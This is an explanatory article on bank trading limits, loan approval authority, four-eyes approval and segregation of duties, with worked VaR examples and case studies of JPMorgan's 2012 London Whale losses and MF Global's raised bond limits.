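# Trading limits, loan approval authority, four-eyes approval and segregation of duties in banking

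## How banks limit, share and check authority

Trading limits, loan approval authority, four-eyes approval and segregation of duties are internal controls that determine who may commit a bank's money, how much, and with whose agreement. A limit caps the size, risk or loss that a person, desk or system may take on without further approval. Four-eyes approval requires a second person to approve an action before it takes effect. Segregation of duties divides a process among people or departments so that no single person can start, approve, record and settle the same transaction. Every sizable bank has some version of all these controls, as do most large companies outside finance.

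Banks need controls on authority because directors cannot review every trade and loan. A bank must let many employees make commitments on its behalf, and a few of them can lose more in an afternoon than they will earn in their lives. The Basel Committee, the main global standard setter for bank regulation, describes sound internal controls as "essential to the prudent operation of banks" in its 1998 guideline, *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations*.

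It is hard to say when a bank should loosen its limits on a trader or loan officer. Someone with good results will ask for more authority, and the bank has good reason to want to agree because doing so seems likely to bring more profit. But good results can come from luck as well as skill, or from a risk that has not yet caused a loss. Banks have long faced this problem, and it now arises with AI agents, software that carries out several steps towards a goal using tools such as payment or trading systems.

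### From the board to the trading desk

Authority in a bank starts with the board of directors, which approves the bank's risk appetite. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) defines risk appetite as the total level and types of risk that a bank is willing to take on, decided in advance and within what it can bear. Senior executives and committees then divide this total among the businesses. A risk committee might give one share to the bond business and another to corporate lending. The head of the bond business then divides its share among desks, and each desk head divides the desk's share among traders. In lending, authority passes from a credit committee through regional managers to the loan officer who meets the borrower.

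The delegation-of-authority schedule records all this in a table of who may commit the firm to what, up to which amount, and who decides above that amount. The example below is invented and much shorter than a real schedule would be. Anything above the amounts in one row goes to the row below.

| Who decides | Largest bond position | One-day 99% value-at-risk | Total lending to one borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
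| Trader, or loan officer | $50m | $1.5m | $1m |
| Desk head, or regional credit manager | $150m | $4m | $10m |
| Head of markets, or chief credit officer | $400m | $10m | $50m |
| Executive risk committee | $1bn | $25m | $250m |
| Board | Above $1bn | Above $25m | Above $250m |

Authority usually belongs to the post, so a trader who moves to another desk loses the old limit. Nobody can delegate more authority than they hold, and a manager who delegates remains answerable for what happens. Limits also apply to the combined total of related commitments. Otherwise a loan officer with $1m of authority could lend $900,000 to a company and another $900,000 to its subsidiary without the regional manager's approval.

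Firms outside banking also set approval limits for spending and contracts. In a manufacturing company, a plant manager might sign purchase orders up to $25,000, a division head up to $250,000 and the finance director up to $2m, with the board deciding on anything larger. A common abuse is to split one purchase into several invoices, each just under the limit. The remedy, as in banking, is to add related invoices together and apply the limit to the total. A contract with a small annual fee can commit the firm for ten years, so a well-drafted schedule of limits counts the contract's whole value.

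If limits exist only in a written schedule, an employee can still exceed them. In many legal systems, an outsider can hold a firm to a deal that an employee appeared to have the authority to make, even if it broke the firm's internal rules. The firm can discipline the employee, but it still owns the position. This is one reason banks build the limits into their trading and payment systems, which can block an order before it reaches the market.

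Regulators have started to ask for something similar for senior management, whose responsibilities are often vaguer than those on a trading desk. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new guidelines under which EU banks keep a written map of senior duties. The map shows how the bank makes decisions and who reports to whom, and it should reveal any activity that nobody is responsible for. The board-level management body approves the map, and supervisors can ask to see it. Because the map only assigns responsibilities, a bank still needs a schedule of monetary limits to go with it.

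### One trade from order to settlement

Suppose a trader in the first row of the invented schedule holds $30m of thirty-year US government bonds and wants to buy $20m more. The trading system compares the $50m total with her limit and checks that her mandate covers this kind of bond and that the bank has approved the dealer on the other side. It then lets the order through. If she had tried to buy $25m more, the system would have held the order until her desk head approved it.

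A bank has bought bonds as soon as its trader agrees a price with the dealer. The trader records the amount, price, time and counterparty, and her part in the transaction should end there. She belongs to the front office, the staff who trade or sell. The back office confirms, settles and records what the front office has done.

The dealer sends its own confirmation straight to the back office, where a clerk compares it with the trader's record. If the trader typed $2m instead of $20m, or entered a better price than she got, the two will not match. The back office then arranges settlement, the exchange of bonds for cash, which for US government bonds usually happens the next business day. One clerk prepares the payment and a second releases it. Afterwards the finance department reconciles the bank's books with statements from the custodian that holds the bonds and the bank that holds the cash.

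Overnight, a separate risk team recalculates the trader's position. It values her bonds at prices from an outside source, because a trader who supplies the prices for her own holdings can overstate her profit. By morning, the desk head has a report of the position, the day's gain or loss, and how much of each limit the trader has used.

### What the limits measure

The simplest limit caps the size of a position, for example at $50m of bonds or a certain amount with one issuer. It is easy to understand and a computer can check it instantly, but positions of equal size can carry very different risks. Holdings of $50m in three-month government bills will barely change in value in a week, while the same amount in shares of a small mining company might lose a third of its value.

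Banks therefore add a limit on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a position is estimated to exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1%. The calculation for the trader's $50m takes a few lines. Suppose that the bond's price has a daily volatility of 1%, meaning that the standard deviation of its daily change is 1% of its value. One standard deviation is then $500,000. If daily changes follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) around an average of about zero, a fall of more than 2.33 standard deviations has a probability of 1%. So:

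one-day 99% VaR = 2.33 × 1% × $50m = about $1.17m

This is within her $1.5m limit. In a year of 250 trading days, she should expect to lose more than $1.17m on two or three days.

The same arithmetic can combine positions. If two traders each hold a position with a VaR of $1.17m and the two prices move independently, the combined VaR is $1.17m times the square root of two, or about $1.65m. It is less than the sum because one trader's bad day will often be an ordinary day for the other. If the prices move in lockstep, it is the full $2.33m. The desk head in the invented schedule has a limit of $4m and might have four traders with limits of $1.5m each. If all four use their full limits, the desk stays within its own limit only if their positions are different enough, because four identical bets would bring its VaR to $6m.

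VaR does not measure how large the losses are on the worst days. If price moves followed a bell curve, the trader would lose about $1.33m on average on the worst 1% of days, only slightly more than the VaR itself. But very large price moves happen far more often than a bell curve predicts. VaR can also miss a large loss entirely. Suppose a position earns a little on most days and loses $20m on one day in 200. That is 0.5% of days, so the loss falls outside the 99% that the calculation covers, and the 99% VaR shows no loss.

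The bank estimates volatility from recent prices, so a calm year produces a low VaR and seems to leave room for larger positions. At a volatility of 0.5%, a $100m position would still have a VaR of $1.17m, so only the size limit would stop our trader from holding it. A one-day VaR also doesn't account for a position that takes two weeks to sell. If daily changes are independent, the VaR over ten trading days is the one-day figure multiplied by the square root of ten, or about $3.7m, and even that may be too low if buyers have disappeared. Banks backtest their models by comparing past forecasts with the losses that followed, but a model can do well for years when nothing extreme happens.

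A stress-loss limit caps what a position would lose in a severe event chosen by the risk team, without assigning the event a probability. If the event is a 10% fall in long-dated bonds, the trader's $50m position would lose $5m, so a stress limit of $6m would leave her $1m of room. The limit's usefulness depends largely on who picks the events. People tend to choose crises they remember, and a desk that helps to write the scenarios has an interest in mild ones. The Basel Committee similarly says that scenario exercises for operational risk (losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events) need strong governance and independent review because they rest on judgement.

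A stop-loss limit applies after money has been lost, unlike size, VaR and stress limits, which apply beforehand. It caps the loss a trader may run up over a day or a month. On reaching it, she must cut the position or stop trading until someone senior has looked at it. Two bad days could be enough to reach a monthly limit of $2m. The rule can force a sale at the worst price of the month, and if the market jumps overnight, the loss may be far past $2m before anybody can act. The case for the rule is that a trader who is $2m down and fears for her job may have a lot to gain and little more to lose from another large bet, so the bank takes the decision away from her in advance.

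### Hard limits, soft limits and breaches

Nobody may cross a hard limit without prior approval, and the system will often block an order that would breach it. A soft limit is a warning: a trader may exceed it, but she must report this and explain what she intends to do. Many banks set a soft limit at perhaps 80% of the hard one, so that the trader has to discuss the position while there is still time to adjust it.

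A limit breach is an exposure or loss above its limit, which the bank must reduce or someone with higher authority must approve. Some breaches result from a trader's decision, such as buying too much, and others from changes in the market. If volatility doubles from 1% to 2%, the VaR on an unchanged $50m position rises from $1.17m to $2.33m, which puts a trader with a $1.5m VaR limit in breach even if she has placed no orders. The cause affects how the bank judges her, but the excess exposure must be reduced or approved in either case.

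Procedures differ in detail, but a sound one works roughly as follows. The risk team finds the breach, because a desk may be slow to notice its own breaches. It tells the trader, the desk head and whoever set the limit, and it records the time, amount and cause. The desk then brings the position back under the limit by a deadline. If there is a good reason to keep the position, someone higher in the schedule, never the person who caused the breach, may approve an exception in writing, for a stated amount and with an expiry date. In the invented schedule, the desk head can approve a VaR of $2.33m, but $4.5m would have to go to the head of markets.

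A bank can end a breach more easily by raising the limit or changing how it measures the risk. Sometimes this is right, because the old limit was carelessly low or the model was faulty, but it leaves the bank with the same exposure that somebody had earlier thought too large. In its guidance on operational risk, the Basel Committee says that risk reports should list breaches, that banks should track approved exceptions and cases where managers overrode a control, and that boards reviewing limits should consider how often breaches happened, how many there were and of what kind. This information gives the board some chance of telling whether such a change is justified. A limit that people break every month is either set at the wrong level or has no effect on what they do, and a list of single breaches, each with a good excuse, may not show which.

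### Two people on one step, different people on different steps

In four-eyes approval, also called dual authorisation or maker-checker, one person makes an entry and another checks and releases it. It works well against slips, such as an extra zero or a wrong account number, and against fraud by an employee acting alone. It works only if the checker has a real chance to find problems. The checker needs a separate login, the original documents as well as the maker's summary, time to read them, and enough independence to refuse. A checker who sees only the screen the maker filled in can't tell a false invoice from a true one. The maker may also type carelessly because someone else will check, and the checker may approve too quickly because the maker is competent.

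The four-eyes principle also applies to senior management at some institutions. A&O Shearman reports that certain branches of non-EU banks in the EU must have at least two suitable people, based in the member state, who effectively direct the business.

Segregation of duties makes it harder for one person to cause a loss and hide it. Someone who both trades and records the trades can hide a loss without much skill, by inventing an offsetting trade, holding back the dealer's confirmation, or booking the loss to an account that nobody reads. If someone else keeps the records, the trader needs that person's help or has to deceive them every day. The Basel Committee warns that giving one person or team conflicting duties, without dual controls or other safeguards, may allow them to conceal losses and errors. At Barings, a British merchant bank that collapsed in 1995, Nick Leeson ran both dealing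 and settlement in the Singapore futures office and hid losses there until they were too large for the bank to survive.

Banks need both four-eyes approval and segregation of duties. A second signature on a payment will not expose a trader who books false prices, and a separate back office will not catch its own clerk's typing error unless somebody checks the clerk's work. Both controls rest on the assumption that two people will not fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in twenty would join in a particular fraud. If a payment needs two employees who decide independently, both will be willing in one case out of 400. If the second simply goes along with the first, the figure returns to one in twenty, and the second signature adds no protection. Two people can also fail together deliberately, through collusion. If they trust each other, or both gain from the trade, they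 can produce an order, an approval, a confirmation and a payment that agree in every detail, because they wrote all of them.

Evidence or people from outside a colluding group can help expose a scheme that no arrangement of signatures within the group will reveal. A custodian's statement, for example, comes from a firm with no part in the scheme. The Basel Committee's list of traditional controls includes a holiday policy under which staff are away for at least two consecutive weeks while a stand-in opens their post and answers their queries. The list also includes checking for returns that seem too good for the business that produced them, such as unusually high profits from a supposedly low-risk, low-margin trading activity. Under the guideline, the bank first considers whether a control has failed, although most managers would see those profits as grounds for a higher limit.

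### The three lines of defence

Banks usually divide the work of setting limits, monitoring them and checking that the monitoring takes place among three lines of defence. The first line is the business units, which take the risks and are responsible for identifying and controlling them, including reporting their own failures. The second line is the independent risk function, which forms its own view of the risks and challenges the business units' account of them. The third line is independent assurance, in practice mostly internal audit. Auditors examine how the business units and the risk function do their work, and report to the board or its committees.

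Risk managers' independence depends mainly on whether the people they oversee can penalize them. If the head of trading sets the risk manager's pay, the risk manager will be more lenient. The Basel Committee therefore wants the staff who monitor and enforce risk policy to have authority independent of the units they oversee. In larger banks, the operational risk function should report outside the businesses that generate the risk, and its managers should have enough standing to do their jobs. Small banks, which may not have room for a separate department, can get some of the same effect by separating duties and having someone independent review the work. Besides checking compliance, auditors should judge whether the whole framework still suits the bank and whether the risk function is independent.

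These expectations predate the current text. The Basel Committee first issued its operational risk principles in 2003, and the present chapter draws on its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). The committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), released for comment that February, rearranged its existing guidance by subject and placed the 1998 internal control framework in a chapter on corporate governance. It was not intended to add new expectations. The committee's guidelines are not law, and it has no formal power over any country. The guidelines take effect as national regulators adopt them. Under the committee's core principle on internal control and audit, which Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024) reproduces, the national supervisor determines whether a bank's controls are adequate.

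With three layers of checking, everybody may assume that somebody else is looking. The layers are also less separate than they look on a chart, because the risk function often works from data that the trading desk supplies, and auditors may arrive a year after the event. Still, the alternative is to let the people who earn the profits judge the risks alone, and that seems unlikely to be better.

### Why banks grant authority in steps

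A bank will usually start a new trader far below the full $50m limit and raise her limit over time.

The first reason for a limit is to contain the cost of error. If a trader can hold up to $10m of bonds, a 10% fall in their price costs the bank at most $1m; with a $50m limit, it could cost $5m. The limit protects the bank whether she misreads the market or presses the wrong key, and the bank doesn't need to know anything about her for it to work. Similar thinking applies to new products and systems. The Basel Committee notes that their risk may grow when they move beyond the introductory stage and become a material source of revenue, and it asks banks to monitor changes during and after their introduction for differences from the risk they expected.

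The other reason for a small limit is to let the bank see how a trader behaves before much depends on it. Keeping the limit low for years is safest, but the bank may then never find out how she behaves when a loss is large enough to frighten her. A trader who wants a bigger limit also has a strong reason to be careful until she gets it.

A bank needs years of results to distinguish skill from luck, even for a very good trader. If her expected yearly profit equals the standard deviation of that profit, her average result after one year is typically one standard error above zero. It takes four years to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for calling a result more than chance, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of time. Among 100 traders with no skill and an expected profit of zero, about 16 will do at least as well in any one year as the good trader does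 on average, assuming their results follow the bell curve. A bank that raises limits after one strong year will therefore raise them for a fair number of unskilled traders.

A new trader's conduct shows sooner than her skill. Within weeks, a desk head can see whether she books her trades at once, reports her own mistakes, keeps to the products in her mandate, and can explain a loss by the same reasoning that led her to take the position. This is better evidence of her honesty and care than a year's profit, but it is little evidence of her skill. Neither good conduct nor several profitable years can rule out tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses, because a short record usually doesn't include such losses.

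## JPMorgan, 2012: trading limits that were raised or redefined when breached

A small team of traders in London earned JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, about $2 billion in the five years to the end of 2011. They ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives held by the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO). In 2012 the portfolio lost $6.2 billion. Between January and April of that year, the CIO breached its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times, and the bank's systems reported these breaches to managers and risk officers as they happened.

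Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published internal emails and risk reports with its March 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The bank's own management task force had reported two months earlier. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, doubted the task force's independence because it described its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself. The task force's criticisms of the bank are still good evidence, since the bank had no reason to invent them, but its excuses need support from other sources.

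### What the portfolio held and why it grew

The CIO invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in safe bonds. Its head, Ina Drew, was among the bank's most senior executives. The Synthetic Credit Portfolio was a sideline for the office that began trading in 2007. Its stated purpose was to make money when companies got into financial trouble, and so offset some of the bank's losses on loans.

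It did this with credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named company defaults. Traders quote the premium as a spread in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so protection on $100m of debt at a spread of 100 basis points costs $1m a year. Many of the London team's swaps covered an index, a basket of a hundred or so companies. When investors worry more about default, spreads widen, so anyone who has bought protection gains and anyone who has sold it loses.

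The team made about $1 billion in 2009, after the financial crisis. In 2011 it made $453m, of which roughly $400m came from the bankruptcy of American Airlines' parent company in November. The traders had deliberately positioned themselves for that gain, but the year's profit was weak evidence of how they would do in a year with no large default.

In December 2011 senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that closing enough positions to do this would cost about $500m, so they chose instead to keep much of the protection they had bought on riskier companies and sell protection on safer ones. The premiums they received would help pay for the protection they held, and the two sides were supposed to offset each other.

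This made the portfolio much bigger. According to the Senate subcommittee, its net notional, the face value of the contracts after matching ones cancel out, rose from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of the year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The positions were so large that other dealers noticed them and called the trader behind them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. A trader in that position can't exit quietly, because other dealers know what he will have to buy back. The two sides of the portfolio also failed to offset each other. The bank's own daily figures showed losses of $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, and it later turned out that these figures understated the losses.

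### January: a higher VaR limit, then a new model

The first important limit was on value-at-risk (VaR). JPMorgan calculated VaR at 95% confidence, so it expected to lose more than its VaR on about one day in twenty. The CIO had a VaR limit of $95m and the whole bank had one of $125m. In mid-January the CIO's new positions pushed both figures over their limits, and the bank exceeded its own limit for four days in a row.

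Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, had to approve any change to the firm-wide limit. Risk staff asked them for a temporary limit of $140m until the end of January. In the request, staff named the CIO as the main cause of the breach and mentioned that it expected approval for a better VaR model within days. Hogan agreed, and Dimon replied "I approve." The CIO's own limit was temporarily raised to $105m at about the same time.

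So far the bank had followed a sound procedure for exceptions. But the request described the excess as a problem that the new model would soon remove, and no one who approved it seems to have asked whether the bank wanted the extra risk from these positions if the old model was right.

The bank approved the new model on 30 January. Applied to the CIO's positions of 27 January, it gave a VaR of $66m, compared with $132m under the old model. The change of model alone took the CIO from 39% above its permanent limit of $95m to 31% below it. If VaR had grown in proportion to the positions, the traders could then have increased them by 44% before reaching the limit.

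A mathematician in the CIO had built the model. According to the task force, he had never built a VaR model before, and he did not get enough help. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied figures from one to the next by hand. One formula contained an error that the task force found only after the losses. To work out how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. Suppose a rate goes from 100 to 102:

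intended: 2 ÷ 101 = 1.98%

actual: 2 ÷ 202 = 0.99%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum made every movement come out at half its true size. That halved the estimated volatility, and therefore VaR. The formula probably doesn't explain the whole fall from $132m to $66m, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways and was supposed to produce a lower figure. However, an error that lowers the figure attracts less attention when everyone expects it to fall.

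The bank's Model Review Group, which sat outside the CIO, had to approve new models. The group knew that the model relied on manual spreadsheets and approved it on the understanding that the CIO would automate it, which the CIO never did. The task force found that CIO staff had pressed for a quick decision while the limit was in breach, and that reviewers may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws as a result. It did not find that the reviewers had approved a model they thought was wrong.

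On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and revised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from the $67m it had reported in April to $129m.

A breach can expose a bad model. But a desk over its limit has a strong motive to find fault with the model, and a desk within its limit has none, so errors that overstate risk will get corrected and errors that understate it will survive. JPMorgan could have reduced this problem by requiring the desk to cut its positions under the old model before switching to the new one, or by running both models side by side for a few months and applying the stricter figure, but it did neither.

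### The credit-spread limits

The CIO also had a $5m limit on CS01, the amount it would gain or lose if every credit spread widened by one basis point. It exceeded the limit in January and stayed over it for months, and by April CS01 was more than ten times the limit. The CIO's managers and risk officers received notices of the breach. They could have ordered the traders to reduce the position or proposed a higher limit with reasons, but for weeks they did neither. They argued that CS01 was a poor measure and should be replaced.

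The CIO staff's argument had some merit, because a one-basis-point move is a bigger event for a safe company, whose spread might be 100 basis points, than for a risky one, whose spread might be 600. They preferred to assume that every spread widens by 10% of its current level. To see how much this choice can matter, suppose a desk has sold protection on safe companies and loses $6m for each basis point their spreads widen. It has also bought protection on risky companies and gains $1m for each basis point their spreads widen.

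| Assumption | Safe companies | Risky companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every spread widens by 1 basis point | –$6m | +$1m | –$5m |
| Every spread widens by 10% (to 110 and 660) | –$60m | +$60m | $0 |
| Only the safe companies' spreads widen by 10% | –$60m | $0 | –$60m |

The desk appears to have no risk on the measure in the second row. The third row is closer to what hurt JPMorgan, since the traders depended on a relationship between safe and risky companies that did not hold. A better measure of a general rise in spreads would not have captured that risk. By the end of March, the CIO's portfolio had exceeded the limit on the preferred measure too.

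### The estimate of a $6.3 billion loss

One calculation did come close to the eventual loss. New capital rules required large banks to calculate a comprehensive risk measure for credit derivatives, which estimates the loss a portfolio should exceed in only one year out of a thousand. In late February the bank's central modelling staff calculated it for the London positions and got $6.3 billion, far above the January result.

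They sent the figure to Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, who wrote to a colleague on 2 March that the numbers looked "like garbage". C. S. Venkatakrishnan, who oversaw the bank's risk models, investigated and replied that the models explained the increase. The traders had added about $33 billion of positions that would lose money if spreads widened. Weiland and the traders continued to question the calculation while the portfolio grew for another two weeks.

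The measure existed to set capital and had no limit attached, so nobody had to approve anything. The figure could therefore remain a matter of technical disagreement between risk specialists, even though it would have far exceeded any sensible loss limit.

The $6.3 billion estimate is slightly weaker evidence than its closeness to the eventual $6.2 billion loss suggests, though that closeness has made this the most quoted episode in the case. The figure was an estimate of an extreme loss, one that should almost never happen if the estimate is accurate, and not a forecast. The portfolio also grew after February, so the same calculation would have given a higher number by the end of March. Still, the estimate showed that this sideline could lose several billion dollars, and that should have been reason enough to alert someone above the CIO.

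In March the portfolio also breached its stress-loss limits and its stop-loss advisories, which were warning levels that did not require anyone to stop trading. On 23 March Drew ordered the traders to stop trading. A week later the bank's internal auditors rated the controls on the CIO's European credit trading as needing improvement. Across all limits and advisories, the subcommittee counted six breaches in the third quarter of 2011, about 170 in the first quarter of 2012 and about 160 in April alone. It concluded that the bank had mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

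### The bank's account and the Senate's

JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update*, presented to investors in July 2012, described "CIO judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter as poor. Most of those responsible left or were forced out, and the bank recovered some of their pay and halved Dimon's bonus for the year. It also pointed out that it had made a record profit of $21 billion in 2012, so the loss had never threatened its survival.

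The bank and the subcommittee disagreed about what the portfolio was for. The bank said the portfolio began as a hedge and changed into something else in early 2012. The subcommittee found no document specifying which loans or bonds the portfolio was protecting, or how much protection they needed, and concluded that the traders had been making bets with the bank's money. The missing documentation is a strong point against the bank, because without it nobody could have worked out how large the hedge should be, and any limit on its size would have been a guess.

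The task force and the subcommittee also disagree about the new VaR model. According to the task force, the staff who proposed it sincerely believed that the old one was too conservative. The subcommittee put more weight on emails in which CIO staff looked forward to the lower figures and the room these would create under the VaR limit. Both could easily be true, because people who stand to gain from a lower number often sincerely believe in it, and whether they do hardly matters for controlling risk.

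The sharpest disagreement is over what the bank told outsiders. On 13 April, a week after the first newspaper stories, Dimon dismissed the matter on a call with analysts as "a complete tempest in a teapot". The subcommittee accused the bank of misleading investors and its regulators. The bank replied that its executives had made mistakes in good faith, relying on what the CIO had told them. It could point to the traders' valuations, which priced their positions at the favourable end of the range that dealers quoted. In July the bank had to reduce its first-quarter revenue by $660m. In 2013 US prosecutors charged two of the traders with hiding losses, but they dropped the case in 2017.

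Managers at the bank received reports showing the breaches, so how the traders priced their positions doesn't explain what happened with the limits. Regulators also criticised the bank's controls over its own reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted in its order that on 10 May 2012 JPMorgan announced a loss of about $2 billion and stated in its quarterly report that its disclosure controls were effective. In January 2013 the bank accepted orders from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main supervisor of US national banks. In a filing, JPMorgan described many of the changes in those orders as consistent with what its task force and a board committee had recommended. In September 2013 it paid about $920 million to US and British regulators to settle their cases.

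### Bad limits, weak risk staff or too much trust

Poor design explains part of what happened. The limits applied to the CIO as a whole, and until May 2012 the Synthetic Credit Portfolio had none of its own. No rule capped its notional size, so it was able to triple in three months. The task force noted that JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded the same products, had much more detailed limits. But breaches of the CIO's limits did reveal the problem, repeatedly and from the middle of January, when the losses were still small. Bad design seems to have mattered mainly because it gave people a respectable reason to discount these warnings, since they could agree that a measure such as CS01 was crude.

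The task force also described the CIO's risk function as understaffed and some of its staff as lacking the skills for the job. The CIO's risk committee seldom met, and nobody from outside the CIO regularly attended. Weiland's reaction to the $6.3 billion estimate fits this account, because a risk officer who wanted to restrain the traders would have had good reason to take the estimate seriously. But several people outside the CIO also had a chance to intervene. The Model Review Group approved the model, Hogan and Dimon approved the higher VaR limit, and Venkatakrishnan defended the loss estimate, but this led to no change in the positions. More independent staff inside the CIO would have helped only if their objections could have forced a cut in the positions, or at least a decision by someone accountable for it.

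The remaining explanation is the managers' trust in the desk. Dimon told a Senate committee in June 2012 that the bank had been somewhat complacent about the CIO, and perhaps overconfident. The task force concluded that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". In its July presentation, JPMorgan also acknowledged that scrutiny of the CIO had not kept up as its activities changed. Unlike the other two accounts, trust explains why capable people outside the CIO saw the breaches and accepted the explanations that came with them. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it consists mostly of what executives said afterwards, and an executive may prefer to admit to trusting a colleague too much than to having read a warning and done nothing. There is also no way to know how the same managers would have treated identical breaches by a desk with a history of losses.

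The record suggests that crude limits and trust in the desk both contributed to the failure, but that trust contributed more. If managers had distrusted the desk, even crude limits would have led them to look closely in January. Instead, five profitable years had made the CIO's own explanation seem more likely than the one the limits pointed to. Those years revealed little about the new risk, because the $157 billion portfolio of March 2012 differed from the one that had earned the money.

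### What US rules now require of trading desks

In early 2012 no US rule specified exactly how a bank had to handle a breach of a trading desk's limit. Congress had passed the Volcker Rule in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule bars banks from proprietary trading, which is short-term trading for their own profit, with exceptions for activities such as market making (standing ready to buy and sell for customers) and hedging. But regulators did not agree on the detailed text until December 2013, and the losses in London influenced the debate over it.

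The 2013 text requires a bank that relies on the market-making exception to set limits for each trading desk. These must cover the amount, type and risk of the desk's holdings, its exposure to particular risk factors, and how long it may keep a position. A desk that exceeds a limit must get back within it as promptly as possible. Any trade that would exceed a limit needs review and approval under a written escalation procedure. To raise a limit, even temporarily, the bank must produce an analysis showing that the increase is consistent with the rule, and someone independent must review both the analysis and the approval.

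Dimon's two-word approval would not have met that standard. But the rule might not have covered the more important event of that month, the adoption of a new model that halved the measured risk. The model left the limit itself at $95m, so on a narrow reading there was no increase to justify. The London traders also had no customers to make markets for, so the bank would have had to rely on the hedging exception. That exception requires written policies with limits on the size and age of positions, and evidence that a hedge reduces specific, identifiable risks. JPMorgan would have struggled to provide such evidence for this portfolio.

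Regulators loosened the rule in 2019. According to Protiviti (2019), a consulting firm, a bank that trades within internal risk limits set under the rule's conditions now counts as engaging in permitted market making or underwriting. The revision also simplified the hedging criteria. The changes took effect in January 2020, and ABA Banking Journal (2019) reported that banks had until January 2021 to comply. Internal limits still control risk, but staying within them now also helps a bank show that its trading is legal. This gives the bank another reason to obey its limits, but also to set them high.

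A 2018 draft of the Volcker rule revisions would have gone further on breaches. In the trade magazine Risk.net's *Volcker rule revisions may complicate compliance, experts warn*, the consultant Michael Bailey interpreted the draft as requiring banks to notify regulators promptly every time they breached a limit. The final version instead requires banks to keep records of breaches and limit increases and hand them over when asked. This lighter duty is easy to defend on grounds of cost. JPMorgan's supervisors at the OCC received reports of the CIO's breaches in 2012 and did not act on them either, so prompt notice would have helped only if an examiner had treated it as a reason to ask about the positions.

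The strictest requirements now apply to fewer banks. According to ABA Banking Journal (2018), the 2018 draft reserved the full compliance programme for banks with more than $10 billion of trading assets and liabilities. GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime* puts the revised rule's threshold at $20 billion. JPMorgan is far above both thresholds.

These duties still appear in a 2026 notice from the OCC. PolicyRisk's summary of the notice lists them for banks with significant trading: a compliance programme, an attestation by the chief executive, records kept for at least five years, and measurements within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The measurements include each desk's limits and how much of them it used. The OCC estimates that the 39 institutions under its supervision will together spend 20,410 hours a year on the paperwork, or a little over 500 hours each.

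A separate proposal would also write desk limits into the capital rules. *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), an analysis of the new US capital proposals by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that a large bank would have to define its trading desks, each with a single business strategy, a common set of risk measures and joint trading limits. The Synthetic Credit Portfolio would not have qualified as a desk, because it had no limits of its own until May 2012.

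## MF Global, 2010–2011: position limits raised for a chief executive

Jon Corzine, the chief executive of MF Global, a large futures broker, wanted higher limits and also chaired the board that had to approve them. At JPMorgan, by contrast, senior executives approved higher limits for their subordinates. Between the summer of 2010 and June 2011, MF Global's limit on European government bonds rose from $1 billion to $8.5 billion. The firm filed for bankruptcy on 31 October 2011.

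Much of the detail comes from the House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012), which the Republican majority's staff wrote after more than fifty interviews. The senior Democrat on the inquiry agreed with many of its observations but thought others needed further comment, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Capuano Releases Addendum to Majority Staff Report on MF Global* (2012).

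In February 2008, a missing control allowed a trader in MF Global's Memphis office to bet against wheat prices with more than 16,000 futures contracts, far above his limit, and he lost $141.5m. MF Global then hired Michael Roseman as its chief risk officer. He told Congress in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012) that he introduced a risk appetite statement, delegations of authority and a procedure for reporting breaches, and that the board approved the first two.

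Under MF Global's rules, an officer could trade only if a more senior officer reviewed and approved the trades. Corzine, the chief executive, wanted to trade, but no officer was senior to him, so a subcommittee of directors agreed to review his positions.

### Immediate profits and later demands for cash

Corzine and his traders thought the market was too pessimistic about countries such as Italy and Spain. In May 2010 European governments had created a bailout fund, and the bonds MF Global bought would mature before the fund expired. The firm paid for them through repurchase agreements (repos), in which a borrower sells bonds for cash and promises to buy them back at a slightly higher price. A repo is in effect a loan with the bonds as collateral.

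Suppose that MF Global buys bonds for $100m and that they will pay $104m, including interest, in a year. A clearing house lends it $97m at 2% and holds the bonds. MF Global puts up the other $3m. At the end of the year the clearing house is owed $98.94m, so the profit is:

$104m – $98.94m – $3m = $2.06m

MF Global's repos ran to the bonds' maturity, so the firm did not expect to get the bonds themselves back. US accounting rules treated such a deal as a sale, which let MF Global take the bonds off its balance sheet and record the $2.06m at once, long before it received the cash.

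But it still bore the loss if a government defaulted, and it had to provide more cash if the collateral lost value. A clearing house lends less than the bonds are worth, and the difference is called the haircut. It can raise the haircut when it becomes more worried. In the example, the demands for cash, or margin calls, might look like this:

| Situation | Value of bonds | Haircut | Maximum loan | Extra cash MF Global must find |
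|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100m | 3% | $97m | None |
| Price falls by 10% | $90m | 3% | $87.3m | $9.7m |
| Haircut also rises to 15% | $90m | 15% | $76.5m | $20.5m |

If the bonds then pay in full, MF Global gets the extra cash back and still makes its $2.06m, but in the meantime it has to find ten times that amount. These haircuts are realistic. MF Global's clearing house asked for as little as 3% at first, and in November 2010 it imposed 15% on some of the firm's Irish bonds.

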